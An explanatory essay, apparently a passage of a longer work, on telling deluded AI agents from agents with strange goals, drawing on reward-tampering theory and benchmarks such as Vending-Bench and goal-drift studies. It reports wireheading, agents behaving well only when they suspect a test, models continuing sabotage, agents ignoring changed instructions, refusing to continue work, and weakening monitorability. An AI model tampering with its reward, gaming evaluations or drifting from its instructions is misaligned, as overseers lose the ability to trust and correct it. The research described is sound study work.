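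None of these agents needs a false belief to use the box. They choose false inputs, and the reward-seeking agent does so because it has correctly worked out what the box does. It can alter its reward and leave its other information untouched, so it can still see an empty warehouse while its reward stays at 1. Ring and Orseau note that, unlike a human drug user, it keeps its ability to reason and to receive information. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents blind themselves because they have to replace their observations. They then don't know what happens next, but they may remember why they can't see.

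### Hibbard's remedy

These agents misuse the box because their utility depends on what they observe. Arbital's *Environmental goals* describes the same problem in an agent that gets a reward signal when someone sees an apricot on a plate. Its makers want the apricot, but a capable agent pursuing the signal will find other ways to produce it.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes that an agent should first learn a model of the world from its actions and observations, and then calculate utility from the model. If *h* is the agent's history, *q* is the model that best explains it, and *z* is a possible history of the hidden states in that model, the utility is

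*u*(*h*) = Σ P(*z* | *h*, *q*) × *u*_q(*h*, *z*),

where the sum runs over every *z*. Hibbard compares this with his concern for his dogs. He can't see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges their happiness by that belief. A film about happy dogs would change his observations without changing his view of how his own dogs are doing.

In one of his examples, a switch that the agent can observe directly keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new value at random. The agent scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts the next value. If it watches the switch, it is right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, so it averages 0.875. The agent doesn't use the box, because controlling what it sees would make it lose track of the switch and lower its average to 0.5.

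A maximiser that wants actual paperclips already has a utility function of this kind. Hibbard's remedy gives an agent a motive to observe accurately, but it doesn't guarantee an accurate model. He shows that it works in two small examples but doesn't prove it for agents in general. If the world is fully predictable, an agent that has learned its rules gains nothing more by observing it. The designers also have to describe the goal before the agent has built its model, and their description may match nothing in that model, for example if they tell an AI to look for souls and its model contains none.

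The model may also be wrong from the start. Hibbard points out that random changes in the environment might coincide with one of the agent's actions, so that the agent learns a connection that doesn't exist. In a later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), he says that a bad model causes much simpler failures than tampering does. If he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair, even though his goal was right and he had not tampered with what he saw.

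### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

Some agents become deluded through the way they learn from their own behaviour. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes how this happens in sequence models, such as language models, which learn to predict the next item in a series. If such a model learns from records of an expert at work, it can act by doing whatever it predicts the expert would do next.

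In the simplest case, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model shown only the expert's choices and their results correctly learns that the box the expert opens always contains the prize. When the model then has to choose without being told where the prize is, it picks a box at random. It treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is, so it predicts a win with certainty even though its chance is 50%.

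Seeing the frog would expose that mistake. The problem is worse when outcomes are less certain, as with the five slot machines that Ortega and colleagues also consider. One machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. The table shows how confident a model would be that the machine it has just pulled is the best one.

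| Stage | If its own pull counts as evidence | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pull | 20% | 20% |
| After the pull, before the result | 60% | 20% |
| After a loss | 33% | 8% |
| After a win | 82% | 43% |

After a losing pull, the model's confidence in the machine rises from 20% to 33%, when it should fall. The pull counts six to one in favour of this machine over any other, and the loss counts only three to one against it, so each losing pull doubles the odds in the machine's favour. A model that kept pulling a bad machine would become more confident in it with every loss, which is a delusion by the definition used here. This can happen without any motive for self-deception, and even when the model has all the evidence it needs.

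The correction is to treat an action differently when the agent chose it. Let θ be the hidden fact (here, which machine is best), *a* the action and *o* the result. The two ways of updating are

- P(θ | *a*, *o*) ∝ P(θ) × P(*a* | θ) × P(*o* | θ, *a*), when the expert acted
- P(θ | do(*a*), *o*) ∝ P(θ) × P(*o* | θ, *a*), when the agent acted.

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and "do" marks an action the agent itself chose. The second formula leaves out P(*a* | θ) because the agent didn't know θ when it chose. The agent can learn from the results of its actions but not from having chosen them. Ortega and colleagues ran each method three times for 20 rounds. Without the correction, the model settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs, while with it the model ended up mostly pulling the best machine in all three. Three runs are very few, but the same result follows from the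 arithmetic.

To make the correction, an agent has to know which actions were its own and what caused what. Developers can train a model to behave this way if an expert is available to say what they would have done in each situation the model gets into. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues considered training with recorded examples alone to be an open problem. They also noted that the error is small when the agent's observations reveal most of what the expert knew.

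*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski et al., 2024) gives the example of a language model that doesn't know who wrote a paper and guesses "Maxwell". The guess is now part of the text the model is continuing. Because people who name an author usually have a reason to, the model treats its own guess as evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper and repeats the name with more confidence. A larger model trained on more of the same data would have the same fault.

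Douglas and colleagues propose training the model further on its own actions and their results. A model that has learned from a successful stock trader predicts a profit whether it buys or sells. Once its training data include its own trades, many of which lost money, it no longer treats its own purchases as evidence that the price will rise. They prove that repeated retraining removes this kind of delusion in a simplified setting, and they report improvements in small games. Ortega and colleagues had warned that retraining a model on its own writing would only confirm its delusions. The two claims are compatible because the trading data include real outcomes, which are missing from a web page full of a model's guesses.

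Douglas and colleagues also found a related error, in which an agent mispredicts its own future choices. In a game of three rounds, a player chooses a heart or a diamond each time. Three diamonds always win, and starting with a heart wins half the time whatever follows. A model trained on the games of random players learns that only a quarter of those who start with a diamond go on to win, so it tends to start with a heart. But if it did start with a diamond while aiming to win, it would choose diamonds in the other two rounds and win every time. It underestimates its chance of winning after a diamond because it predicts its own later choices from those of random players. Retraining reduces this error too.

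*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats such delusions as one kind of error caused by hidden factors. Its standard example is a driving program that can see the car's brake light on the dashboard. In recordings of human drivers, the light is often on just before the driver brakes again, because a hazard on the road caused both. The program may learn to brake whenever the light is on, and then keep braking because its own braking keeps the light on.

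An agent with one of these faults can discover it by comparing its past confidence with what happened, but not by checking how sure it is. If it was certain of the prize 100 times but found a frog about 50 of those times, it has good evidence that something is wrong, as long as it can trust its record of what it found.

### Readings that cannot change the odds

Suppose a maximiser's counter reads one million. Either a million paperclips exist, or someone has spoofed the counter so that it shows a million whatever is in the warehouse. The agent starts out 90% sure that the clips exist, which is odds of 9 to 1. Evidence changes the odds according to how much better one hypothesis predicts it than the other:

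new odds = old odds × P(evidence | clips exist) / P(evidence | counter spoofed).

Both hypotheses predict a reading of one million with certainty, so the fraction is 1 and the odds stay at 9 to 1, even after a thousand more readings.

The agent then weighs the warehouse's contents on scales that have no connection to the counter. If the clips exist, the weight matches with a probability of 0.99, and if the counter is spoofed, it matches with a probability of only 0.2. A match multiplies the odds by 4.95, to about 45 to 1, so the agent is now 97.8% sure. A mismatch would have cut its confidence to about 10%. Further checks, each independent and equally reliable, give these results if they all match:

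| Evidence | Agent that began 90% sure | Agent that began 50% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 readings of the counter | 90% | 50% |
| One matching check | 97.8% | 83.2% |
| Two matching checks | 99.5% | 96.1% |
| Three matching checks | 99.9% | 99.2% |

The two agents come to agree because the checks can tell the hypotheses apart. The counter never brings them any closer.

But someone who can spoof a counter might also tamper with the scales. Suppose the first agent divides its 10% doubt into 9% for a spoofed counter and 1% for a forger who fakes every check the agent could make. Matching checks soon eliminate the first possibility but not the second, so the agent's confidence that it isn't deluded never reaches 98.9%. After about five matching checks, that confidence starts to fall slightly, because scales that haven't been tampered with occasionally disagree with the counter and the forger's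 never do.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves that an agent whose reward readings may be false has no strategy that guarantees a high true reward, unless it can assume something about how its sensors fail. Every possible world has a twin in which a true reward of *r* becomes 1 − *r*, but the sensors are wrong in a way that keeps every reading the same. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both. If it earns a true reward of 90 over 100 steps in one, it earns 10 in the other. In one of the paper's examples, a cleaning robot gets the maximum reading when it stands in the shower. The robot has no more reason to blame that reading on a short circuit than to suspect the reading it gets for baking a cake.

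Caring about the true reward doesn't solve this. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent that treats readings only as evidence can still do almost as badly as possible, even if only two of the situations it visits give false readings, if it can't learn which two. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) make a similar point about goals in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. An agent trained with rewards may conclude that its makers were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute that.

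Everitt and colleagues find that an agent can rule out delusion if it has the right prior knowledge about its viewpoints. If it knows that at most *q* of them are corrupt, it needs more than 2*q* views of the same thing, so that most of them are accurate. For example, it needs three counters if at most one is faulty. A single viewpoint is enough if the agent already knows it is safe. Without some such assumption, the agent can't distinguish a world in which every viewpoint is accurate from one in which they are all corrupt in a consistent way.

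### Whether the agent is in a simulation

The most thorough deception would be a simulation, in which the agent's whole world is a program running on someone else's computer. An AI has more reason than a person to consider this possibility, because developers do test AI agents in artificial environments.

Some checks could expose a crude simulation, just as they could expose the spoofed counter. A test environment might contain customers who never reply, or steel that doesn't rust. Each realistic detail the agent finds makes a crude simulation less likely. A perfect simulation would produce exactly the same observations as the real world, so no observation changes the odds between them. The agent can only argue about the odds it started with, for instance by asking how many such simulations anyone would be likely to run.

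If the agent is in a perfect simulation and believes it isn't, it is mistaken but not deluded, because the evidence available to it doesn't count against its belief. The same is true of an agent that a perfect forger has fooled about its stock. The simulated agent's belief that a million paperclips exist might be true if simulated clips count as paperclips. Whether they count depends on how the agent translates its goal, as it did when the agent discovered that its clips were patterns in fields.

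Doubt about whether it is in a simulation often makes no difference to what an agent does. Suppose a new factory would produce 1,000 paperclips in the real world, and nothing in a simulation affects the number of real ones. Even an agent that is 99% sure it is in a simulation would expect ten more real paperclips from building the factory than from doing nothing. The doubt matters if people outside the simulation would respond to the agent's behaviour. Suppose the agent could make 1,000 paperclips by taking its neighbours' steel. It believes that if it is in a simulated test, the testers will make 5,000 real paperclips if it leaves the steel alone. It will leave the steel alone if it thinks the chance of a test is above one in six.

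### Confidence without certainty

An agent can't rule out every possible delusion by giving each one a probability of zero, and it would be a mistake to try. If it gives a hypothesis zero probability, no evidence can change its mind, because multiplying zero by anything leaves zero. An agent that was certain it wasn't deluded therefore couldn't recover if it was. Cromwell's rule is the advice to avoid assigning zero probability for this reason. *AIXIjs* (2017), a thesis on idealised agents, reports that people informally use "Bayes Hell" for the situation of an agent that has given the true hypothesis zero probability.

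An agent that can't rule out delusion can still be justifiably confident that it isn't deluded, and it can work out how confident it needs to be. Suppose that weighing the stock to check the counter means making 1,000 fewer paperclips, and that discovering a spoofed counter would save 100,000. A check exposes a spoofed counter 80% of the time. If the chance of spoofing is 10%, a check saves 8,000 paperclips on average. After one match, another check would save about 1,760 on average, so the agent should check again. After two matches, the agent is 99.5% sure that the counter isn't spoofed. A third check would save only about 360 on average, less than the 1,000 given up, so the agent should go back to making paperclips.

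This calculation assumes that the agent reads the scales correctly. If a fault in its reasoning made it read every result as a match, the effect would be the same as if the forger had faked every check. The maximiser that explains away the evidence about its staples has a fault like this, and all its checks seem to it to succeed. An agent can't remove this doubt by proving that its own reasoning is sound, because no consistent reasoner of the kind Gödel studied can do that.

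The agent can still use checks that don't depend on the part of itself that may be deluded. For example, before examining its stock, it can write down that anything that fires into paper and can't be slid off again counts as a staple. If it later finds itself making excuses for 400 such objects, it can compare them with the written rule. It can also have a separate system with a different design compare the results. Copies of itself would be much less useful because they would probably have the same fault, and outvoting bad viewpoints works only if most viewpoints are good.

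Some tests are too dangerous to repeat. Ring and Orseau describe an agent that wants only to preserve its own code, in an environment that deletes the code for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. After enough experience, the agent never takes that action again. If the environment later changes and the action becomes harmless, the agent will still believe that the action is dangerous, because it no longer tests that belief.

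## Whether observers can tell a deluded AI from one with strange goals

People watching an AI can weigh its stock on their own scales, so they may catch a false count that the AI would miss. But when the AI does something odd, they also have to work out whether it has a false belief or an unusual goal, and its behaviour may fit either.

### What choices reveal

An agent that maximises expected utility chooses based only on the product of each outcome's probability and utility. This is why Jessica Taylor's two agents could have different probabilities and utilities and still always choose the same wire. For the same reason, an agent's choices may not show whether it is deluded or has strange goals.

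Suppose a sealed crate holds either steel wire or copper wire, and the records show that half of all such crates hold steel. One agent accepts those odds but cares three times as much about paperclips if the crate holds steel. Another cares about all paperclips equally but is 75% sure that the crate holds steel. Each has to choose a setting for its machine before opening the crate.

| Setting | Paperclips if steel | Paperclips if copper | Value to the agent with unequal stakes | Value to the agent that is 75% sure | Value with even odds and equal stakes |
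|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 400 | 0 | 600 | 300 | 200 |
| Copper | 0 | 1,000 | 500 | 250 | 500 |
| General | 240 | 240 | 480 | 240 | 240 |

The first agent's values are double the second's, so both agents rank the options the same way and choose the steel setting. An ordinary maximiser would choose copper. An observer can see that both agents are unusual, but cannot tell that one has a strange goal and the other a mistaken belief.

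New evidence may help. Suppose someone holds a magnet to the crate and gets a result that is nine times as likely with copper as with steel. Both agents switch to the copper setting if they revise their probabilities correctly. A deluded agent that dismisses the test and stays 75% sure of steel will keep the steel setting, but an observer could still explain that choice by a stranger goal. An agent that accepted the test and cared 27 times as much about paperclips in the steel case would also keep the steel setting. Such a goal seems contrived, so an observer may be tempted to dismiss it.

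### Why simplicity does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that preferring simple explanations isn't enough. They describe an agent by a reward function, *R*, which gives each action in each situation a number, and a planner, *p*, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair fits the observed behaviour, π, if

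*p*(*R*) = π.

Any reward function fits any behaviour, because some planner produces that behaviour whatever reward function it receives. One would like to rule out such planners as too complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and find that some useless explanations are among the simplest:

- The agent wants nothing, and its planner just produces this behaviour.
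- The agent gets a reward for doing exactly what it does, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The agent gets a penalty for doing exactly what it does, and always takes the worst action available.

A realistic account of someone's aims and biases takes a longer program than any of these, and an opposite account is about equally simple. Reversing the sign of the reward function and making the planner reverse it back leaves the behaviour unchanged. An agent that fills the world with paperclips could therefore be one that wants paperclips and plans well, or one that wants to avoid them and plans so badly that it makes them anyway.

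The result depends somewhat on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the right explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore state it for "reasonable" languages, and admit that nobody has settled which languages those are. They also point out that watching the agent in more environments may not help. An observer has to assume something about how the agent reasons, and can't derive that assumption from behaviour alone. People make such assumptions about one another all the time, and often agree on who is being irrational.

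The theorem that a competent agent's choices reveal its world-model avoids this problem because the observer sets the agent's goals and assumes the agent is good at reaching them. Someone watching a finished AI with unknown goals can't do that, but may have other evidence.

A different task can sometimes separate belief from desire. Suppose the first agent cares extra only about paperclips made from the steel in this crate. An observer can offer both agents a bet that pays 100 other paperclips if the crate holds steel and takes away 200 if it holds copper. The agent that is 75% sure of steel expects to gain 25 and accepts, while the agent that thinks steel and copper are equally likely expects to lose 50 and refuses. No bet can tell them apart if the first agent's extra concern covers every paperclip in a world where the crate holds steel.

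The observer could also ask the agents what they think is in the crate, although an agent may lie or misdescribe itself. Or the observer could look inside the agent for the estimate it is using, change it, and see whether the choice changes too. Researchers can get all these kinds of evidence from language models by varying their tasks, questioning them in English and inspecting the numbers they compute.

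### Agents that ran a small business

A language-model agent is a language model inside a program that repeatedly prompts it for the next action, carries out that action and returns the result. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) puts such agents in charge of a simulated vending machine. An agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day, and has to find suppliers, order goods by email, set prices and restock the machine through a helper program. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. A person with no previous knowledge of the task played once, for five hours. The table gives some of the results from February 2025. Net worth includes unsold stock.

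| Player | Average final net worth | Worst run | Average days until sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 |
| Person (one run) | $844 | $844 | 67 (end of the run) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 |

In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept track of its bestsellers and noticed that it sold more at weekends. But every model had runs that went badly wrong, usually in the same way. The supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that day the agent assumed that the goods had already arrived. It told the helper to restock the machine, and the helper reported that the goods were missing. The agent then tried to solve the problem, when it only needed to wait a few hours.

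In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided the system had failed and announced it was closing the business. The $2 fee was still being charged to its account, which was good evidence that the business was open. The agent concluded instead that someone was stealing its money, reported this to the FBI, and refused to continue, saying there was no business left to run. Its first mistake about the delivery was ordinary, but by the end it was explaining away evidence against its belief, as a deluded agent does. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, too early, and then sent a supplier daily and increasingly wild legal threats, though the supplier had delivered.

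We can tell that these agents had false beliefs because the simulation recorded what was delivered, the instructions specified the goal, and the agents wrote down what they thought was happening. One agent, Gemini 2.0 Flash, gave up on its business, then noticed the date on an old email and worked out that its goods had arrived. It restocked the machine and started selling again, as we would expect if a false belief rather than a new goal had stopped it, though this is only one run.

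Overloaded memory doesn't seem to explain the breakdowns. Some models stopped selling long after their memory had filled, others well before, and across models the correlation between the two dates was only 0.17.

*Project Vend* (2025) describes a real-world trial in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. At one point it referred to a conversation with a person who didn't exist, and said it would deliver orders itself, wearing a blazer and tie. When staff pointed out that a language model can't wear clothes, it became alarmed and tried to email the company's security team. It then persuaded itself that the confusion had been an April Fool's joke, which was also false, and went back to work. The false belief was about the agent itself. Its job was the same throughout, so the goal alone doesn't explain why the belief appeared or went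 away.

More recent tests are longer. Vending-Bench 2 covers a simulated year, and in its Arena several agents compete, each with its own vending machine. But *AutoVend* (2026), a related benchmark, points out that final results alone reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed. A poor balance could come from a false belief, a changed goal or incompetence.

### Agents that fixed on one objective

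In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) looked for something like the narrowing that critics expect of a paperclip maximiser. They tested two small, already old models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, with ten runs each of 100 steps on four tasks. After every step, the model saw a separate score for each objective.

| Task | What the models did |
|---|---|
| Keep one quantity near a target | Mostly succeeded |
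| Keep two independent quantities near their targets | In some runs, pushed one far above its target |
| Build up two totals evenly | Tended to put everything into one |
| Harvest a resource that regrows | Took too much (Haiku) or too little (GPT-4o mini) |

The worst failures often followed a period of sensible behaviour. In one run, GPT-4o mini balanced two quantities for several steps and then began adding more and more to one of them. Near the end it added 325 in a single step, leaving that quantity almost 11,000 above its target. That step earned 325 points for the addition and lost about 110,000 for the excess.

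Someone who saw only these actions might conclude that the agent wanted as much of the quantity as possible, but it might instead have believed that more was better, although its scores showed the opposite. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several other causes, including that the model was continuing the pattern of its own recent actions. That could explain the run without a strange goal or a delusion. The agents could reply only with numbers, so they stated no beliefs that might help to decide between these explanations. Pihlakas and Kuriakose illustrate the failures but don't count how often each occurred. They report that a hint about the need for balance improved performance on the task with two totals but didn't stop the failures.

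### Goals that shift during a long task

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested directly whether agents drift away from a goal and why. Each agent manages a stock portfolio. Its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives at the start, sets its goal as either maximising profits or minimising carbon emissions. The agent then receives news stories and emails that favour the other goal but don't order it to switch. The drift score is the share of the budget the agent invests as its goal requires without this pressure, minus the share it invests that way under pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2.

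When the prompt simply stated the goal, the four models' scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 if the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 if it was low emissions. Telling the agent that this was its "one and only" goal reduced the drift considerably. In a harder version, the agent first had to pursue profit as a means to cutting emissions, and then return to cutting them. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of seeking profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs of this kind, though it sometimes failed to sell all the old ones.

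At the end of some runs, Arike and colleagues asked the agents to state their goal. Models that had drifted further were more likely to state a goal that differed from their instructions. These answers are useful evidence because they matched what the agents did, but they don't show whether an agent's goal had changed or it had a false belief about its goal. The agent could still see the system prompt, so if it thought it had been told to maximise profits, it was mistaken about what the prompt said. Asking "What did your instructions tell you to do?" as well as "What is your goal?" might separate the two cases.

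The main cause seems to have been imitation of earlier actions. When Arike and colleagues replaced an agent's earlier replies with random sentences, drift increased with the number of these random replies. Filling the same space with a single repeated token had much less effect. Arike and colleagues call the evidence suggestive because most correlations were not statistically significant.

Newer models resist the pressure better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran a similar simulation and found essentially no drift over 30 steps in any model except GPT-4o mini. But when newer models took over a portfolio from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Of the models tested in March 2026, only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted doing so.

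Some models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, usually identified the right goal but didn't pursue it properly. In one version of the test, most models invested new money correctly but failed to sell the unsuitable stocks they had inherited. In these cases the models acted wrongly without being deluded about the goal, so there was no false belief about it to correct.

In another experiment, Menon and colleagues rewrote the system prompt partway through a run, changing the goal from profit to low emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently kept seeking profit. The researchers say the models may not have noticed the change, or may have chosen to ignore it. The researchers can't tell which, even though they wrote the instructions and could read everything the models produced.

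The way an AI drifts from its instructions may help observers tell whether it is deluded or has strange goals. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) finds that coding agents are much more likely to break an instruction that conflicts with values they hold strongly, such as privacy and security, than one that agrees with them. Forgetfulness should affect both kinds of instruction about equally, so the difference suggests that the agents have preferences of their own, although a preference could also lead an agent to misread its instructions.

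### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A delusion and a strange goal should both make an agent go wrong in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is consistent. They repeated the same tasks many times and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter. Suppose a box holds 1,000 paperclips. A model that always estimates 900 has a squared bias of 10,000 and no variance. A model that estimates 900 half the time and 1,100 the other half has no bias and a variance of 10,000. Their errors are equally large, but only the first model always errs in the same direction. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence". Error-incoherence is unrelated to whether an agent's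 preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This wasn't only because hard questions take longer, since long attempts at the same question were about as accurate as short ones but had less consistent errors.

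Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and, less clearly, more scattered on the hardest ones. In a separate test, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

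These results count against the idea that today's models usually fail because they are pursuing a hidden goal. They also suggest that many failures aren't stable delusions. But researchers can measure bias only if they know the right answer, which is why Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with well-defined targets. They warn that if developers train a model on the wrong objective, consistent error could come to make up most of its error.

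Both findings can be true, even though the runaway agents in *BioBlue* seem to be a counterexample because Pihlakas and Kuriakose stress that their failures were systematic. A model may fail in a clear pattern for 90 steps in one run and do well in the next, as also happened with the vending machines. In that case, the fixation or false belief belongs to a particular run and its history, and a single trial can't show what the model is generally like.

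*Utility Engineering* (2025) finds more order in models' stated preferences. It has models choose between outcomes and tests whether one utility function can account for their choices. The fit improves as models become more capable. This is compatible with the scattered errors seen in long tasks, because a model could have consistent preferences between briefly described outcomes and still carry out a long plan unreliably.

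Such questions also partly avoid the sealed-crate problem. If a question describes an outcome as certain, how likely the model thinks that outcome is shouldn't affect its choice. But the model may still have false beliefs about what the outcome would lead to. If it preferred a million paperclips to a new hospital, it might value paperclips more, or it might wrongly think the hospital would close within a week. Its preferences could be consistent even if its beliefs were false.

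### What models can report about themselves

Stated beliefs would be better evidence if models could observe their own workings. Researchers at Anthropic tested whether they can in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). They told a model that they might inject a "thought" into its internal activity, and on some trials they added a pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters. They then asked whether it noticed an injected thought and what the thought was about. Models sometimes detected the injection and named the right concept. Claude Opus 4.1 did so before producing any text from which it could have inferred the concept.

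The experiment works because the researchers know what they injected. They also need control trials, with no injection, because otherwise a model that always says yes would seem to detect everything. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a related study, the model is told that half the trials are controls. Suppose there are 50 trials of each kind. A model that says yes every time is right on all 50 injected trials, but its answers don't distinguish them from the controls. A model that says yes on ten injected trials and no controls misses 40 injections, but its yes is good evidence that an injection occurred.

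A model might correctly report that something has altered its state but invent details about what that was like. Claude Opus 4.1 described one injected thought as "overly intense", and the researchers think this may have been an embellishment that the wording of the question encouraged. Observers also need to ask the same question repeatedly. When Hägele and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it gave a different response nearly every time, so a single answer would have been poor evidence of its goals.

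A model is even harder to interpret when it suspects it is being tested. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes models that change their behaviour when they detect a test, either by underperforming or by appearing safer than they are. A maximiser that leaves its neighbours' steel alone because it suspects a test looks just like an agent that cares about its neighbours. To interpret such a choice, an observer needs to know the agent's goal and its beliefs, including how strongly it suspects a test.

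The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has encountered this problem in practice. In one set of tests, it gave models a chance to continue an act of sabotage. Claude Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 3% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 never. AISI advises caution about these figures, partly because models are increasingly aware of being tested. A model that rightly suspects a test isn't deluded, but its behaviour in the test doesn't establish what it would do if it thought the situation was real.

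Developers often use a second AI to monitor an agent's actions and written reasoning, as AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected. Observers may therefore be losing some of the evidence that helped them understand the vending-machine agents.

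### Whether fixation and false belief go together

In the vending-machine runs, false belief led into fixation. An agent misjudged a delivery and then devoted itself to complaints, closure notices or legal threats. It had stopped trying to make money, unlike a maximiser whose devotion to its goal distorts its view of the world. In *BioBlue*, agents fixed on one objective without any recorded false belief. The models that inherited a bad portfolio often knew the right goal but failed to act on it. So fixation is not a reliable sign of delusion in language-model agents, and they can behave badly even when their beliefs are true.

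None of these studies tested whether a narrow goal causes false beliefs. To test this, researchers could run the same model in the same simulated business, with either one objective or several, and count how often it explained away evidence about its stock. They could then correct the false beliefs in half of the runs and check whether the fixation ended. They would also need to control for imitation of earlier actions, which can look like obsession even when neither goals nor beliefs are causing it.

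Such an experiment would test only one kind of agent. None of the systems in these studies rebuilt itself between steps, and most got their goals from a prompt, as the models with contemplative instructions did. A self-improving maximiser would have its own goal and might become much better at keeping accurate records. A language model that breaks down over a late delivery is therefore weak evidence about whether a maximiser would be deluded, and no evidence that it would have to be.
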